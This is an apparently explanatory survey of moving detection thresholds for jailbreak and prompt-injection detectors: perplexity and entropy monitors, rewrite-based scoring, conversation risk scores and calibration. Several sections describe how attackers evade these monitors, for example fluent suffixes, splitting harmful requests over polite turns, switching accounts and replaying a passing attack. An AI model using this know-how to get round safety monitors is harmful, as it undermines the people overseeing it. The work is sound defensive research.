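# Detection thresholds that move with the input, and whether they make adversarial inputs harder to craft

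## Scores, thresholds and the attackers they face

Many security systems compute a score for each input and flag the input when its score passes a threshold. Spam filters, malware scanners and network intrusion detectors have long worked this way. So do many safeguards that companies put around large language models, where the inputs to catch are mostly jailbreaks (prompts that get a model to produce what its developer trained it to refuse) and prompt injections (instructions that an outsider plants in a web page or document for an AI system to read). The threshold is usually the same for every input. Some designers vary it, so that a strange-looking text or a message from an account with a bad record is flagged at a lower score than an ordinary one. Proponents argue that such designs also make evasion harder, which is a separate question from whether they make detection more accurate.

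### From a score to a flag

Here, s(x) is the score a detector gives to an input x, with higher scores meaning more suspicion, and τ is the threshold. The detector flags x when s(x) > τ. The action taken after a flag varies. 0DIN's guardrail, SusFactor, returns a suspicion score between 0 and 1, and the customer sets the cutoff and chooses between blocking a prompt and sending it for review. Some scales run the other way. Cloudflare's *Prompt injection detection* scores prompts from 1 to 99, with low scores marking likely attacks.

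Lowering τ catches more attacks but also flags more harmless inputs. The false positive rate, which is the share of harmless inputs flagged, limits how low τ can go in practice. *THRD* (2026) describes a defence that scores the risk of whole conversations. With τ at 1.0 on its scale, the detector missed fewer than 3% of attack conversations but flagged nearly all harmless queries. At 2.0, it flagged fewer than 20% of them, but even a 20% rate would be far too high for a public chatbot. Suppose one prompt in a thousand is an attack, and a detector catches every attack with a false positive rate of only 1%. Out of a million prompts, it flags 1,000 attacks and 9,990 harmless messages, so about ten in eleven flags are wrong.

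Engineers therefore tend to choose a tolerable false positive rate first and derive the threshold from it. For a chosen rate α, such as 5%, *Beyond AUROC* (Tehabsim, Al-Housani and colleagues, 2026) scores a set of harmless prompts and puts the threshold τ at the (1 − α) quantile of those scores, so that a share α of the prompts scores above it. The estimate is unreliable when there are few prompts. *Online Safety Monitoring for LLMs* (Schirmer, Jazbec and colleagues, 2026) allows for that by picking the most sensitive threshold at which (k + 1)/(n + 1) ≤ α, where k is the number of false alarms among n harmless calibration samples. This in effect adds one more harmless sample and counts it as a false alarm.

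The false positive budget holds only for traffic that resembles the calibration set. Tehabsim and colleagues set thresholds for a 5% false positive rate on curated instructions. On real users' prompts, one detector based on a language model's internal activations flagged between 11.6% and 27.2% of harmless messages, depending on the model. Resetting the threshold on real traffic brought the false positive rate back down but also lowered the detection rate. For a simple probe on Llama-2's activations, the false positive rate fell from 19.8% to 4.0%, and the average detection rate across twelve families of attack fell from 95.4% to 70.5%.

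A detector can also rank attacks well but flag few of them. *Prompt Injection Detection is Regime-Dependent* (2026) separates ranking, which is whether attacks tend to outscore harmless prompts, from the decision to allow or block a prompt at a low false positive rate. For one family of jailbreaks that append an adversarial string to the request, Tehabsim and colleagues found that a random attack outscored a random harmless prompt 94% of the time. Yet the detector caught only 11.4% of the attacks at a false positive rate of 5.4%, and all of them at 7.6%. Most of the attacks had scored just below the stricter threshold. This is the case in which a designer would most want to lower the threshold for some inputs and leave it unchanged for the rest.

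### Letting the threshold move

To do that, the detector needs a second quantity to determine which inputs get the lower threshold. An input statistic is any quantity a program can compute from the input, such as its length, its entropy (roughly, how unpredictable its symbols are), or its perplexity (how improbable the text is under a language model). A risk measure, r(x), turns such statistics, or facts about the context such as the sender's record, into one number that sets the threshold. The detector now flags x when s(x) > τ(r(x)). Here τ(r(x)) is a moving threshold, unlike a fixed threshold, which is the same for every input.

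Take the rule τ = 0.9 − 0.4r, with s and r both between 0 and 1, and two inputs, A and B, that both score 0.7. Input A is an ordinary-looking text with r = 0.2. Its threshold is 0.9 − 0.08 = 0.82, and it passes. Input B looks odd and has r = 0.8. Its threshold is 0.9 − 0.32 = 0.58, and the detector flags it. For any input that scores 0.7 the verdict flips at r = 0.5. The risk measure matters only in a middle band, because τ never leaves the range from 0.5 to 0.9: an input that scores 0.5 or less always passes, and the detector flags anything above 0.9 whatever its r. (The condition is the same as s + 0.4r > 0.9, a fixed threshold on a single combined score.)

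Commercial products can vary the threshold in steps. One of Cloudflare's example rules blocks any prompt with an injection score below 20. Others block scores below 30 if the request probably comes from a bot, and below 40 if the prompt also contains personal data. A customer who runs all of these has a moving threshold with three settings. Cloudflare combines the signals to reduce false positives, not to resist evasion.

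Outside security, thresholds often move just to make readings comparable. *Self-Reflective Generation at Test Time* (2025) describes a method that interrupts a language model at uncertain points in its output so that it can correct course. It interrupts when the entropy of the next word exceeds the recent average by more than k standard deviations. A single cutoff would not work for every model, because entropy at the final step ranged from about 0.0002 in one model to about 0.66 in another, and any value sensitive enough for the first would trigger constantly on the second.

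Many of the thresholds that engineers call adaptive or dynamic change over time rather than with the input. *Optimal Thresholds for Anomaly-Based Intrusion Detection in Dynamical Environments* (2016) proposes a lower threshold τ in critical periods and a higher one in quiet periods, and penalizes the defender for every change. In *Keep the Lights On, Keep the Lengths in Check* (2025), a detector for tampered energy-forecasting data updates its threshold using samples it has just classified as benign. *Efficient Adversarial Malware Defense via Trust-Based Raw Override and Confidence-Adaptive Bit-Depth Reduction* (2025) adjusts thresholds batch by batch. Its static version let fewer attacks succeed, but the adaptive version used less computation. To distinguish recalibration from a threshold that moves with the input, one can submit inputs A and B at the same instant. If both are compared with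 the same τ, the threshold is fixed with respect to the input, even if it is often reset.

NIST, the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, has announced a proof that a fixed set of guardrails is not universally robust against adaptive prompts, and concludes that operators should monitor and update their systems continuously. This is a reason to keep revising a detector, but not obviously a reason to adopt τ = 0.9 − 0.4r, because that formula stays the same over time even though the threshold it gives varies with the input.

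### Who is attacking

A calibration set can estimate the false positive rate because harmless users are not trying to beat the detector. The share of attacks the detector misses depends on who the attackers are and what they know.

An unaware attacker does not know the defence exists and submits whatever works on an unprotected system. Tehabsim and colleagues tested only this kind of attacker, one who sends published jailbreaks. An informed attacker knows the whole rule, which in the example means the functions s and r and the constants 0.9 and 0.4. A querying attacker starts without the rule but can send inputs and see either a score or a bare verdict. Informed and querying attackers are both called adaptive, because they design inputs against the particular defence in use.

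NIST (2025), in its taxonomy of attacks on machine learning, calls attackers white-box if they have full knowledge of the system, black-box if they can query it but know little or nothing else about it, and grey-box if they fall in between. Carlini and Wagner (2017), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Easily Detected*, distinguish attackers with zero, perfect and limited knowledge. An attacker with limited knowledge knows how the defender trained the detector but does not have the detector itself.

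A detector's performance can depend heavily on whether the attacker knows about it. Carlini and Wagner examined ten detectors meant to catch images altered to fool a classifier. On handwritten digits, one of them caught 98.5% of the altered images when the attacker was unaware of it, but when the attacker knew about it, the attack succeeded every time. Defences for language models show a similar pattern. In *The Attacker Moves Second*, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) ran adaptive attacks on 12 published defences against jailbreaks and prompt injections. They got past most of them more than 90% of the time, though the original evaluations of most of these defences had reported attack success near zero. They assume that the attacker knows the design, a practice that security researchers trace to the cryptographer Auguste Kerckhoffs in 1883. The reasoning is that designs leak, so a defence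 should not depend on keeping its design secret.

Real attackers often use simpler methods than this. NIST describes a study in which researchers examined 4,600 samples that a commercial phishing-page detector had marked as uncertain and found 100 evasive ones. The attackers had cropped, masked or blurred images, without any optimisation. A defence that stops only attackers who are unaware of it or make little effort is still useful, as long as its results aren't cited as evidence about informed attackers.

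Attackers who can send queries get widely varying amounts of feedback. In *Benchmarking Web Agent Defenses Against Adaptive Visual Prompt Injection* (2026), the attacker has up to 10 rounds of queries, and the feedback can include the defence's own explanation of its verdict. *Are You Reading the Right Thing?* (2026) considers an attacker who sees neither score nor verdict, only how the target model behaves. Using only that feedback, the attacker replaced 53 failed attacks on one model and 234 on another with versions that worked on the model, though the detector may still catch an attack that works on the model.

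### What evasion costs

Search effort is the effort an attacker needs to find an input that does its harm without the detector flagging it. It can be measured in several units, which are hard to convert into one another.

An attacker's effort is easiest to measure in queries. NIST reports that recent black-box attacks on image classifiers typically need fewer than 1,000. Attacks on text models can need many more. Nasr and colleagues note that one standard attack takes 500 steps of 512 queries each, or 256,000 in all, to tune a suffix of 20 tokens (word fragments). Effort can also be measured in computing and time, but their headline result does not measure either. They deliberately gave their attackers ample resources, because they wanted to know whether each defence could hold, not how hard it was to break. They also reject the idea that a defence is secure in the cryptographer's sense if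 breaking it takes a day on a cluster of graphics processors. For a company facing thousands of casual abusers, a day per success might still be a useful deterrent.

Evading a detector can also make an attack less effective. Carlini and Wagner measured how far an image had to depart from the original. Without any defence, the average distortion on digits was 2.05. The detector with the 98.5% record raised it by about 10%, to 2.26. Another detector raised it to 3.81, where people begin to notice that something is wrong with the image. The equivalent in text is a jailbreak that has to be made so mild to pass the detector that the answer is no longer useful.

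Evading a detector also takes labour. *Static Detection of Post-Quantum Cryptographic Algorithms in Stripped Binaries* (2026) tests a detector that looks for the constants of certain encryption schemes in program files, and grades each evasion by the effort involved. Rearranging the data took little effort and lowered the score from 128 to 86 and 64, but the detector still caught the file. Transforming the stored constants lowered the score to 8 and defeated the detector, but required substantial changes to the code. Where a provider closes accounts after repeated flags, each failed attempt also brings the attacker closer to losing an account. In *Gandalf the Red*, Pfister, Terek and colleagues (2025) therefore model an attack as a series of interactions, and weigh the security gained against the burden on legitimate users.

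An attacker can do some of the work of crafting an input against a system other than the target. *Benchmarking Web Agent Defenses* includes a setting in which the attacker reuses pages tuned against a different agent and never queries the target, so a count of queries to the target would be zero.

### Two claims about moving thresholds

One claim is that moving the threshold makes adversarial inputs harder to find, because the attacker must attend to r as well as s. Similar reasoning appears in work on other defences. *Feature Squeezing* (2017), which presents a detector for altered images, calls fooling a classifier while also staying below a detection threshold "a much harder problem" than fooling the classifier alone. An adaptive attack on one configuration later succeeded 68% of the time by the defenders' count and 100% by the attackers', although the defenders objected that the attack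 could change any pixel by any amount. *Moving Target Defense in Credit Card Fraud Detection* (2025) argues that switching between decision boundaries sacrifices little accuracy and improves resilience, particularly against fraudsters who learn over a long period. Those boundaries move over time rather than with the input, so the paper supports the claim only indirectly.

Lowering a fixed threshold also makes adversarial inputs harder to find, so any test of the claim has to measure how much difficulty a moving threshold adds beyond that at the same false positive rate. In *Evading Classifiers by Morphing in the Dark* (2017), attackers with at most 2,500 queries per sample tried to get malicious PDF files past a detector. As the detector's fixed threshold went from 0.45 to 0.4 to 0.35, the best attack's success rate fell from 100% to 68% to 35%. Compared with a fixed threshold of 0.7, the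 example rule is stricter on inputs with r above 0.5 and more lenient on those below. It does not require an input to pass on s and on r separately, so it differs from the case in *Beyond Pattern Matching* (2026), which argues that independent signals an attacker must evade all at once are strictly harder to beat than a stronger version of one signal.

The other claim is that a continuous risk measure is hard to forge, meaning that it is hard to make a harmful input whose measured statistics match those of harmless inputs. According to this argument, deleting a forbidden word is easier than bringing the perplexity, entropy and length of a working attack into the normal range together. *A Dynamic-Adversarial Mining Approach to the Security of Machine Learning* (2018) argues more generally that a restrictive detector forces the attacker to hit "a small and exact range of feature values". The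 drawback, according to the paper, is that the defender can no longer separate inputs that do hit that range from harmless traffic.

Tying the threshold to a continuous quantity does not protect a detector by itself, though. *Setting the threshold for high throughput detectors* (2017) ties an intrusion detector's threshold to the rate at which data arrives, which is continuous, and points out that an attacker able to flood the network could push the threshold to the point where no alert fires. It proposes a separate detector on the data rate as a remedy. The claim that a moving threshold makes the attacker's search harder therefore depends heavily on the claim that r is hard to forge. If an attacker can hold r at zero without effort, the example rule gives that attacker a fixed threshold of 0.9, while a harmless user whose writing looks like input B still has to stay under 0.58.

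## Thresholds computed from the input's own statistics

The example rule τ = 0.9 − 0.4r leaves the source of r open, and the source that takes the least computation is the text itself. As a language model reads a prompt, it computes a probability for every possible next token, so a detector can measure how predictable the text is with almost no extra computation.

### Perplexity and token entropy

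For a text of n tokens, perplexity is

PPL(x) = exp( −(1/n) · Σ log P(xₜ | x₁ … xₜ₋₁) )

where P(xₜ | x₁ … xₜ₋₁) is the probability the model gave to token t after reading the tokens before it. The term −log P is the token's surprisal, which is high when the token was improbable. Perplexity averages the surprisals and then undoes the logarithm. Suppose the model gave four tokens the probabilities 0.5, 0.25, 0.5 and 0.25. Their product is 1/64, and the perplexity is the fourth root of 64, or about 2.8. A fifth token with probability 0.001 would raise it to about 9.1.

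Token entropy describes the model's uncertainty before the next token arrives:

Hₜ = −Σ p(v) · log p(v)

The sum runs over every token v in the vocabulary, and p(v) is the probability that v comes next. If four tokens are equally likely, the entropy is 1.39. If one has probability 0.97 and three others have 0.01 each, the entropy is 0.17. If one of those three comes next, its surprisal is 4.6. Entropy and surprisal can therefore differ sharply at the same position, and a detector that uses only one can miss what the other would show.

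### A perplexity threshold that changes with length

Greedy Coordinate Gradient (GCG), the best-known jailbreak that appends a tuned string to a harmful request, tends to produce gibberish. *Detecting Language Model Attacks with Perplexity* (Alon and Kamfonas, 2023) proposed detecting such strings by their perplexity. *Breaking the Assumptions* (Pratap, Kasyap and Tripathy, 2026) recounts that nearly 90% of the GCG strings had a perplexity above 1,000. But a cutoff on perplexity alone produced false positives, so Alon and Kamfonas trained a classifier on perplexity and the number of tokens.

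A classifier of this kind contains an implicit threshold on perplexity that moves with the input's length. If the length stays at 40 tokens while the perplexity rises, the verdict switches from pass to flag at some value, and at 400 tokens that value may be different. If s is perplexity and r is length, these switching points form the curve τ(r). This description is only approximate for the classifier that Alon and Kamfonas used, which adds up many small decision trees. Its curve can have steps, and its verdict may switch more than once at a given length.

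Perplexity depends on the average surprisal per token, so an adversarial suffix raises it less in a longer prompt. Suppose ordinary text has an average surprisal of 3 per token (a perplexity of about 20), and an attacker appends 20 tokens with an average surprisal of 9. In a prompt of n tokens, the overall average is 3 + 6 · 20/n. At 40 tokens the average is 6, a perplexity of about 403. At 200 tokens it is 3.6, a perplexity of about 37. At 2,000 tokens the perplexity is about 21, close to that of ordinary text. A threshold that catches the same suffix at every length therefore has to fall as the prompt grows.

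Longer harmless texts also have steadier averages, so the threshold can be lower for them without causing more false alarms. If tokens varied independently, the random variation in the average would shrink in proportion to 1/√n, but the suffix's contribution shrinks faster, in proportion to 1/n. With a threshold that falls with length, the suffix's signal is therefore still lost eventually, but in longer texts than with a fixed threshold.

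Windowing deals with dilution more directly. Alshaalan and Rodrigues (2026), in *Detecting Fluent Optimization-Based Adversarial Prompts via Sequential Entropy Changes*, test a version that cuts the prompt into consecutive blocks of w tokens, averages the surprisal in each block and takes the highest average as the score. With blocks of 20, the suffix in the example scores 9 if it fills one block exactly, however long the prompt is, but only 6 if it is split evenly between two blocks. The best block size ranged from 1 to 15 tokens depending on the model, and blocks of 20 did worse than the best size on every model.

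Taking the maximum score across blocks makes false alarms more likely on longer prompts. Suppose each block of harmless text independently has a 0.5% chance of crossing the threshold. A prompt of 10 blocks then has about a 5% chance of a false alarm, and a prompt of 100 blocks has a 39% chance. To keep the same false positive rate at every length, a designer would have to raise the windowed threshold for long prompts but lower the threshold for whole-text perplexity, so the direction of a length adjustment depends on the score being used.

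### A running sum over token entropies

GCG's successors, such as AutoDAN and AdvPrompter, search for effective suffixes that also read fluently. These suffixes can have the same perplexity as harmless prompts. Alshaalan and Rodrigues suggest that entropy can still reveal them, because an attacker who wants both fluent text and a particular effect needs high-entropy positions, where many next tokens are plausible. A fluent suffix may therefore keep entropy slightly high for a long stretch without containing any improbable token.

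Their detector, CPD Online, looks for such a stretch in four steps. It first computes a baseline from the system prompt, the fixed instructions that a developer places before every conversation. The baseline's center, μ₀, is the median of the entropies at each token of the system prompt. Its spread, σ₀, is the median distance of those entropies from μ₀ (the median absolute deviation), multiplied by 1.4826 to put it on the scale of a standard deviation. Suppose the entropies are 1.0, 1.2, 1.4, 1.6 and 4.0. The median is 1.4 and the median distance from it is 0.2, so σ₀ is about 0.3. The outlier, 4.0, has little effect on either figure, but it raises the mean to 1.84.

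Next, the detector standardises the entropy of each token in the user's message:

Zₜ = (Hₜ − μ₀) / σ₀

It then keeps a running sum that can't fall below zero:

Wₜ = max(0, Wₜ₋₁ + Zₜ − k)

The statistician E. S. Page introduced this rule, called CUSUM (cumulative sum), in 1954. It subtracts a constant allowance k at every step and raises an alarm when Wₜ reaches a threshold h. Alshaalan and Rodrigues set k to 0 in their main experiments.

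If h = 5 and a user's message has the entropies 1.7, 1.1, 1.1, 2.0, 1.7 and 2.3, the standardised values are 1, −1, −1, 2, 1 and 3, and the running sum is 1, 0, 0, 2, 3 and 6. The detector raises the alarm at the sixth token and places the start of the suffix at the fourth, because the sum was last at zero on the third. It responded to three moderately high values in a row, although no token in the message came near the system prompt's stray value of 4.0.

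CPD Online applies a fixed threshold h to the highest value the sum reaches over the whole prompt. The threshold for each token moves, because an alarm needs Zₜ ≥ h + k − Wₜ₋₁. In the example, the first token would have needed an entropy of 2.9 to set off an alarm, but the sixth needed only 2.0. The preceding tokens act as the risk measure for the next one. As with the rule 0.9 − 0.4r, the fixed and moving thresholds describe the same detector.

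Alshaalan and Rodrigues tested it on 1,012 suffix attacks from five families and 1,012 harmless prompts, on six open-weight models. They deliberately made whole-text perplexity useless by choosing harmless prompts whose perplexities matched those of the fluent attacks. The relevant baseline is windowed perplexity, at the best block size for each model. The table reports F1, which combines the share of attacks caught with the share of flags that are correct, and AUROC, which is the chance that a random attack scores higher than a random harmless prompt.

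| Model | Windowed perplexity, F1 | CPD Online, F1 | Windowed perplexity, AUROC | CPD Online, AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA-2-7B | 0.74 | 0.82 | 0.77 | 0.88 |
| LLaMA-2-13B | 0.74 | 0.80 | 0.78 | 0.87 |
| Vicuna-7B | 0.77 | 0.77 | 0.85 | 0.82 |
| Vicuna-13B | 0.77 | 0.80 | 0.84 | 0.85 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.83 | 0.85 | 0.91 | 0.91 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 0.80 | 0.85 | 0.85 | 0.91 |

The detector also located the suffix better than windowed perplexity did. On LLaMA-2-7B, 79.6% of the prompts that triggered the detector were attacks in which every alarm fell inside the suffix. For windowed perplexity, the figure was 17% to 46%, depending on the block size.

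Most of the gain comes from the running sum rather than from entropy. On LLaMA-2-7B, a running sum reached an F1 of 0.87 with surprisals and 0.82 with entropies, while scoring tokens one at a time gave 0.73 and 0.70. Alshaalan and Rodrigues still use entropy because the system prompt provides a baseline for it.

On a smaller set of attacks, with the threshold tuned for the best F1, the detector caught 84% of attacks and flagged 29% of harmless prompts, while windowed perplexity caught 82% and flagged 37%. Both false-positive rates would be too high for a public chatbot. When Alshaalan and Rodrigues tuned the threshold on some attack families and tested it on a family left out, the detector lost its advantage, with average F1 scores of 0.45 to 0.49 against 0.47 to 0.51 for windowed perplexity. These scores are low partly because the test set a single family of attacks against the harmless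 prompts, but both methods faced the same mix. Alshaalan and Rodrigues warn that attackers may learn to write suffixes that keep entropy steady, but they did not test any suffixes designed to do so.

A more modest use of the entropy score is to select which prompts get a more compute-intensive check. In a stream of 17,297 prompts, of which 724 were attacks, Alshaalan and Rodrigues sent only those with a high enough score to LLaMA Guard, a language model trained to classify unsafe content. This avoided 42% of the calls at about the same F1, though the share of attacks caught fell from 85% to 82%. Such a gate is an extreme moving threshold, because a prompt that scores too low can't be flagged, however LLaMA Guard would have classified it.

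### Comparing a prompt with its rewrites

Perplexity and entropy measure a prompt's wording, but a jailbreak in plain English, such as a request presented as fiction or safety research, may be worded normally. For these cases, *SRD-GUARD* (Wang, Wan and Wang, 2026) proposes a statistic that measures how much more dangerous a prompt looks after a language model restates it plainly.

SRD-GUARD asks one model to rewrite the prompt five times, keeping the user's objective and dropping unnecessary packaging. Four other models each rate the original and the rewrites for risk from 0 to 10, and the system averages the four ratings for each text. It blocks the prompt if any of the six averages is 6.0 or higher, and forwards it unchanged if all six are below 3.0. Otherwise, it compares the mean score of the rewrites with the score of the original. If the rewrites' mean is higher, it forwards the riskiest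 rewrite to the target model with a warning. If not, it forwards the original with a warning.

Suppose the original scores 4.0 and the rewrites score 4.8, 5.1, 5.5, 4.6 and 5.0. No score reaches 6.0, and the rewrites average 5.0, one point above the original. The target model therefore receives the version that scored 5.5, which has the most dangerous wording. Wang and colleagues found that the target model is more likely to recognise and refuse a harmful request in that form.

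The blocking threshold stays at 6.0, and the difference in averages only determines what the system forwards. But the blocking rule acts as a moving threshold on the original prompt's score. Let g be the amount by which the riskiest rewrite's score exceeds the original's, or zero if no rewrite scores higher. The system blocks when the original's score is at least 6 − g. If one rewrite had scored 6.2, g would be 2.2 and the threshold 3.8, so the system would have blocked an original that scored 4.0.

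Against three published jailbreak methods, SRD-GUARD prevented harmful output in 91% of cases on a Llama-3 model without safety training and in all cases on DeepSeek-V4-Flash. The models refused 8% and 12% of 300 harmless but sensitive-sounding requests, respectively, about two percentage points more than without the defence. Without rewriting, average protection fell from 91% to 51% on the first model and from 100% to 65% on the second, and refusals of harmless requests rose only slightly. The drop in protection is good evidence that the rewrites contain information the original wording hides. The evidence for the comparison of averages is weaker, because Wang and colleagues removed the whole decision module and never tested the comparison separately.

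The ratings are also sensitive to the number of rating models. With one model instead of four, refusals of harmless requests rose to 37% and 50%. Adding a fifth model reduced protection against one attack method from 85% to 66% and raised refusals from 8% to 32%. The defence also requires considerable computation, with 24 ratings per prompt on top of the rewriting. The attackers in these tests did not know about the defence.

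An older defence, Semantic Smoothing, also rewrites the prompt, but its rewriting is meant to break the attack. It runs the model on several paraphrases and takes a majority vote. When Pratap and colleagues tried this against fluent jailbreaks, the jailbreaks' average success rate rose slightly, from 13.3% to 16.0%. A faithful paraphrase of a harmful request is still harmful, and SRD-GUARD depends on this, since its rewrites are useful only if they preserve the harmful objective.

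### What calibration guarantees

A designer can calibrate numbers such as h or 6.0 on held-out harmless data. Schirmer and colleagues use the formula (k + 1)/(n + 1) ≤ α, where k is the number of false alarms allowed among n samples. With 199 samples and α = 5%, k can be at most nine. If a new harmless input comes from the same source as the samples, it is equally likely to take any of the 200 ranks when they are all sorted by score. The detector flags it only if it ranks in the top ten, which has a probability of 10/200, or 5%.

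The guarantee needs no assumption about the shape of the score distribution, but it does need exchangeability, meaning that swapping the new input with any calibration sample would leave their joint distribution unchanged. It also holds only on average over possible calibration sets, so an unlucky set can give a threshold with a rate above α. A stricter version keeps the rate below α for all but a chosen small share of calibration sets, but it sets a more cautious threshold and usually needs more data.

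A low false positive rate does not make the underlying score informative. Schirmer and colleagues, who monitor a model's outputs rather than its prompts, calibrated two monitors to catch wrong answers to mathematics problems. One used ratings from a separate checking model, and the other used the token probabilities that the generating model already produces. Calibration worked equally well for both, but with a permitted false alarm rate of about 30%, the first caught more than 90% of the wrong answers and the second about half.

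Calibration also works for a moving threshold if the designer fixes the form of τ(r) beforehand and calibrates the combined score. But the guarantee covers only the overall false-positive rate. Suppose 80% of harmless prompts look ordinary and the detector flags 2% of them, while the other 20% look odd and it flags 17% of those. The overall rate is 5%, but most of the false flags fall on people who write in an unusual way. A designer can calibrate each group separately, but at α = 5% the formula needs at least 19 harmless samples per group to produce a threshold that can flag anything.

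None of this limits how many attacks get through. *Risk-Certified Prompt Optimization for LLM-as-a-Judge Guardrails* (Jawad, Landeau and colleagues, 2026) applies the method to missed attacks instead, certifying an upper bound on the share that language models acting as judges fail to catch. If a judge catches all of 100 sample attacks, the bound gives 95% confidence that it misses fewer than 3% of attacks of that kind. If the designer tried 20 versions of the judge on the same 100 attacks, the bound for a version with a perfect record rises to 5.8%, because one of the 20 might have done well by luck.

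The guarantee covers only attacks "of that kind" because Jawad and colleagues assume that the sample attacks and the future ones are independent draws from a single distribution. An attacker who picks inputs after the designer has set the threshold breaks this assumption. If the judge misses 2% of the original pool, an attacker who doesn't know the rule can still try attacks until one gets through, then send it a thousand times. The judge now misses every attack it receives, even though the certificate is still true of the original pool. The false positive guarantee still holds, since the harmless users have not changed, but the guarantee about attacks no longer gives any protection.

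### Attacks that look ordinary

Even without an adaptive attacker, these statistics can fail because harmful and harmless inputs produce the same values. *What Intermediate Layers Know* (Nikolenko, Papucci et al., 2026) measured entropy at intermediate layers of three models rather than at the final output. Average entropy was unreliable, with an AUROC of 0.89 on Qwen3, 0.67 on Llama and 0.62 on Gemma in one comparison of harmful requests with ordinary chat prompts. The trend in entropy across tokens, measured as the rank correlation between entropy and position, was more consistent, with AUROCs of 0.79 to 0.83 across the three models.

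On harmful prompts, entropy tended to fall in Llama and Qwen3 but rise in Gemma, so a rule written for one model could flag harmless prompts instead of harmful ones on another. The result also depended heavily on which harmless prompts were used for comparison. When Nikolenko and colleagues repeated the test with harmless prompts that resemble harmful ones in style, the AUROC of their best trend measure fell from 0.94 to 0.35 on Llama and Qwen3. A value below 0.5 means that the harmless prompts usually looked more suspicious than the harmful ones. They conclude that the measure reflects how a prompt is built and is a poor indicator of whether it is harmful.

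A perplexity filter did even worse in an audit by Pratap and colleagues, which tested six defences that inspect or alter the input against 100 jailbreak prompts from more than 40 public sources. The prompts were fluent, and relied on role-play, invented personas and hypothetical scenarios. The filter, run at five thresholds with prompts sent to six models, flagged none of the 3,000 records, 346 of which were successful jailbreaks.

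The figure of 3,000 overstates the evidence, because the same 100 prompts appear 30 times each. The filter was also simpler than Alon and Kamfonas's classifier, since it used a sliding window of 10 tokens and ignored length. The paper counts another 803 records as filtered "without any above-threshold signal", which is hard to reconcile with a detector that never fired. Still, the main finding is unsurprising. Alon and Kamfonas warned that their method fails on jailbreaks written by people, and the attackers in the audit did nothing special to evade the filter.

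For a moving threshold, this is worse than having no signal. If the example rule took its r from perplexity, the fluent jailbreaks would get its most lenient threshold without any effort by the attacker. Harmless prompts that are multilingual, noisy or technical would often get a strict threshold because their perplexity is high.

The audit also included a CUSUM monitor, this one scoring each turn of a conversation instead of each token. The attackers split each harmful request over four polite turns. The monitor flagged 306 (12%) of the 2,526 conversations that ended in a successful jailbreak and 15% of the 3,474 that did not. Half of the runs used a keyword scorer and half a language model, and the pooled figures do not show whether one did better. A running sum can detect a weak signal if it is consistently in the same direction, but the individual turns in these conversations carried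 almost no signal.

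## Thresholds that depend on the user, the history or the stakes

The wording of a request sometimes reveals little about its purpose, as when someone splits a harmful question over four polite turns. A detector can then use facts outside the text, such as who sent the request, what that person asked earlier and how much harm an answer could do. Decision theory gives a precise reason to adjust the threshold using these facts, and this is the strongest argument for moving thresholds in general.

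### The threshold with the lowest expected cost

Let π be the share of inputs that are attacks. Statisticians call this the prior, because it is the probability of an attack before anyone looks at the content. The content enters through the likelihood ratio:

L(x) = P(x | attack) / P(x | harmless)

If L(x) is 3, an attacker is three times as likely as a harmless user to send x. By Bayes' rule, the odds that x is an attack are the likelihood ratio times the prior odds:

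P(attack | x) / P(harmless | x) = L(x) · π / (1 − π)

Suppose a miss costs C_M, a false alarm costs C_F, and correct decisions cost nothing. Passing x then has an expected cost of C_M · P(attack | x), and flagging it has an expected cost of C_F · P(harmless | x). Flagging is cheaper when the odds of an attack exceed C_F / C_M. Dividing both sides by the prior odds gives the rule:

flag when L(x) > (C_F / C_M) · (1 − π) / π

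The threshold on the likelihood ratio is the loss from a false alarm times the odds against an attack, divided by the loss from a miss. Suppose a miss is 100 times as bad as a false alarm. If the prior probability of an attack is 0.1%, the odds against one are 999 to 1, so the ratio must exceed about 10. Raising the prior to 1% lowers the odds to 99 to 1 and the threshold to about 1.

If a missed attack is as bad as 100 false alarms, the right decision on a message with a likelihood ratio L of 3 depends on which group sent it. In a group with a prior of 0.1%, the message has a 0.3% chance of being an attack. The expected loss, measured in false alarms, is 0.3 for passing it and nearly 1 for flagging it, so the detector should let it through. In a group with a prior of 1%, the chance is 2.9%. The expected loss from passing it rises to 2.9, while the loss from flagging it is still nearly 1,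 so the detector should flag it. A fixed threshold on L gives the same decision in both cases, so it is wrong in one of them.

Higher stakes lower the threshold, as a higher prior does. If a miss is as bad as 10,000 false alarms, as it might be for a question about biological weapons, the threshold at a prior of 0.1% falls from 10 to 0.1. The detector then flags some messages that harmless users are several times more likely to send than attackers.

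All of this amounts to a fixed threshold on the probability of an attack. If a miss is 100 times as bad as a false alarm, the rule flags x whenever P(attack | x) exceeds 1/101, or about 1%, regardless of who sent it. The combined score is log L(x) plus the log of the prior odds, analogous to s + 0.4r in the earlier example.

The rule has the lowest expected cost only if π is right. If a small prior is wrong by a factor of ten, the threshold is wrong by about the same factor. The rule also assumes that attackers can't influence the prior. Suppose new accounts send 100,000 messages a day and old accounts send a million, with 1,000 attacks in each group. The thresholds are then about 1 for new accounts and 10 for old ones. If every attacker switches to an old account, the old group contains 2,000 attacks and its threshold should be about 5, but the detector still uses 10. The new group no longer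 contains any attacks, but its users still face the stricter threshold. Attackers can switch groups again after the designer re-estimates the priors.

### Risk that builds up over a conversation

Earlier turns of a conversation are an easily available source of a prior. Mishra, Chukkapalli and Naik (2026), in *Stateful Guardrails for Multi-Turn LLM Systems*, propose a risk score that carries over from turn to turn and combines three signals:

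- Drift is the distance in meaning between the request that opened the conversation and a summary of its current state.
- Accumulation measures how much the model has disclosed about each person, organisation or place. Each disclosed attribute adds a weight, from 0.05 for public information to 0.35 for restricted information. The total is scaled by the square of the share of attributes disclosed, so a nearly complete profile counts for far more than a few scattered facts.
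- Compliance is the trend in the model's refusals over recent turns, and it rises as refusals become rarer.

Each signal is scaled between 0 and 1. The default score is 0.35 · drift + 0.45 · accumulation + 0.20 · compliance, and the system issues a warning above 0.45. If drift is 0.4 and compliance is 0.6, they add 0.26 to the score, and the system warns once accumulation passes 0.42. If drift falls to 0.2 and compliance stays the same, accumulation has to pass 0.58. The threshold on disclosure therefore depends on the other two signals.

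Mishra and colleagues tested the score on 1,200 synthetic conversations of eight user turns each, half of them attacks and half harmless conversations on matching topics. The weighted sum was barely better than chance, with an AUROC of 0.60. At a threshold chosen to catch 90% of attacks, it flagged two-thirds of the harmless conversations. CRA-Net, a small neural network that reads the signals and a few other features turn by turn, reached an AUROC of 0.99 and flagged under 1% of the harmless conversations.

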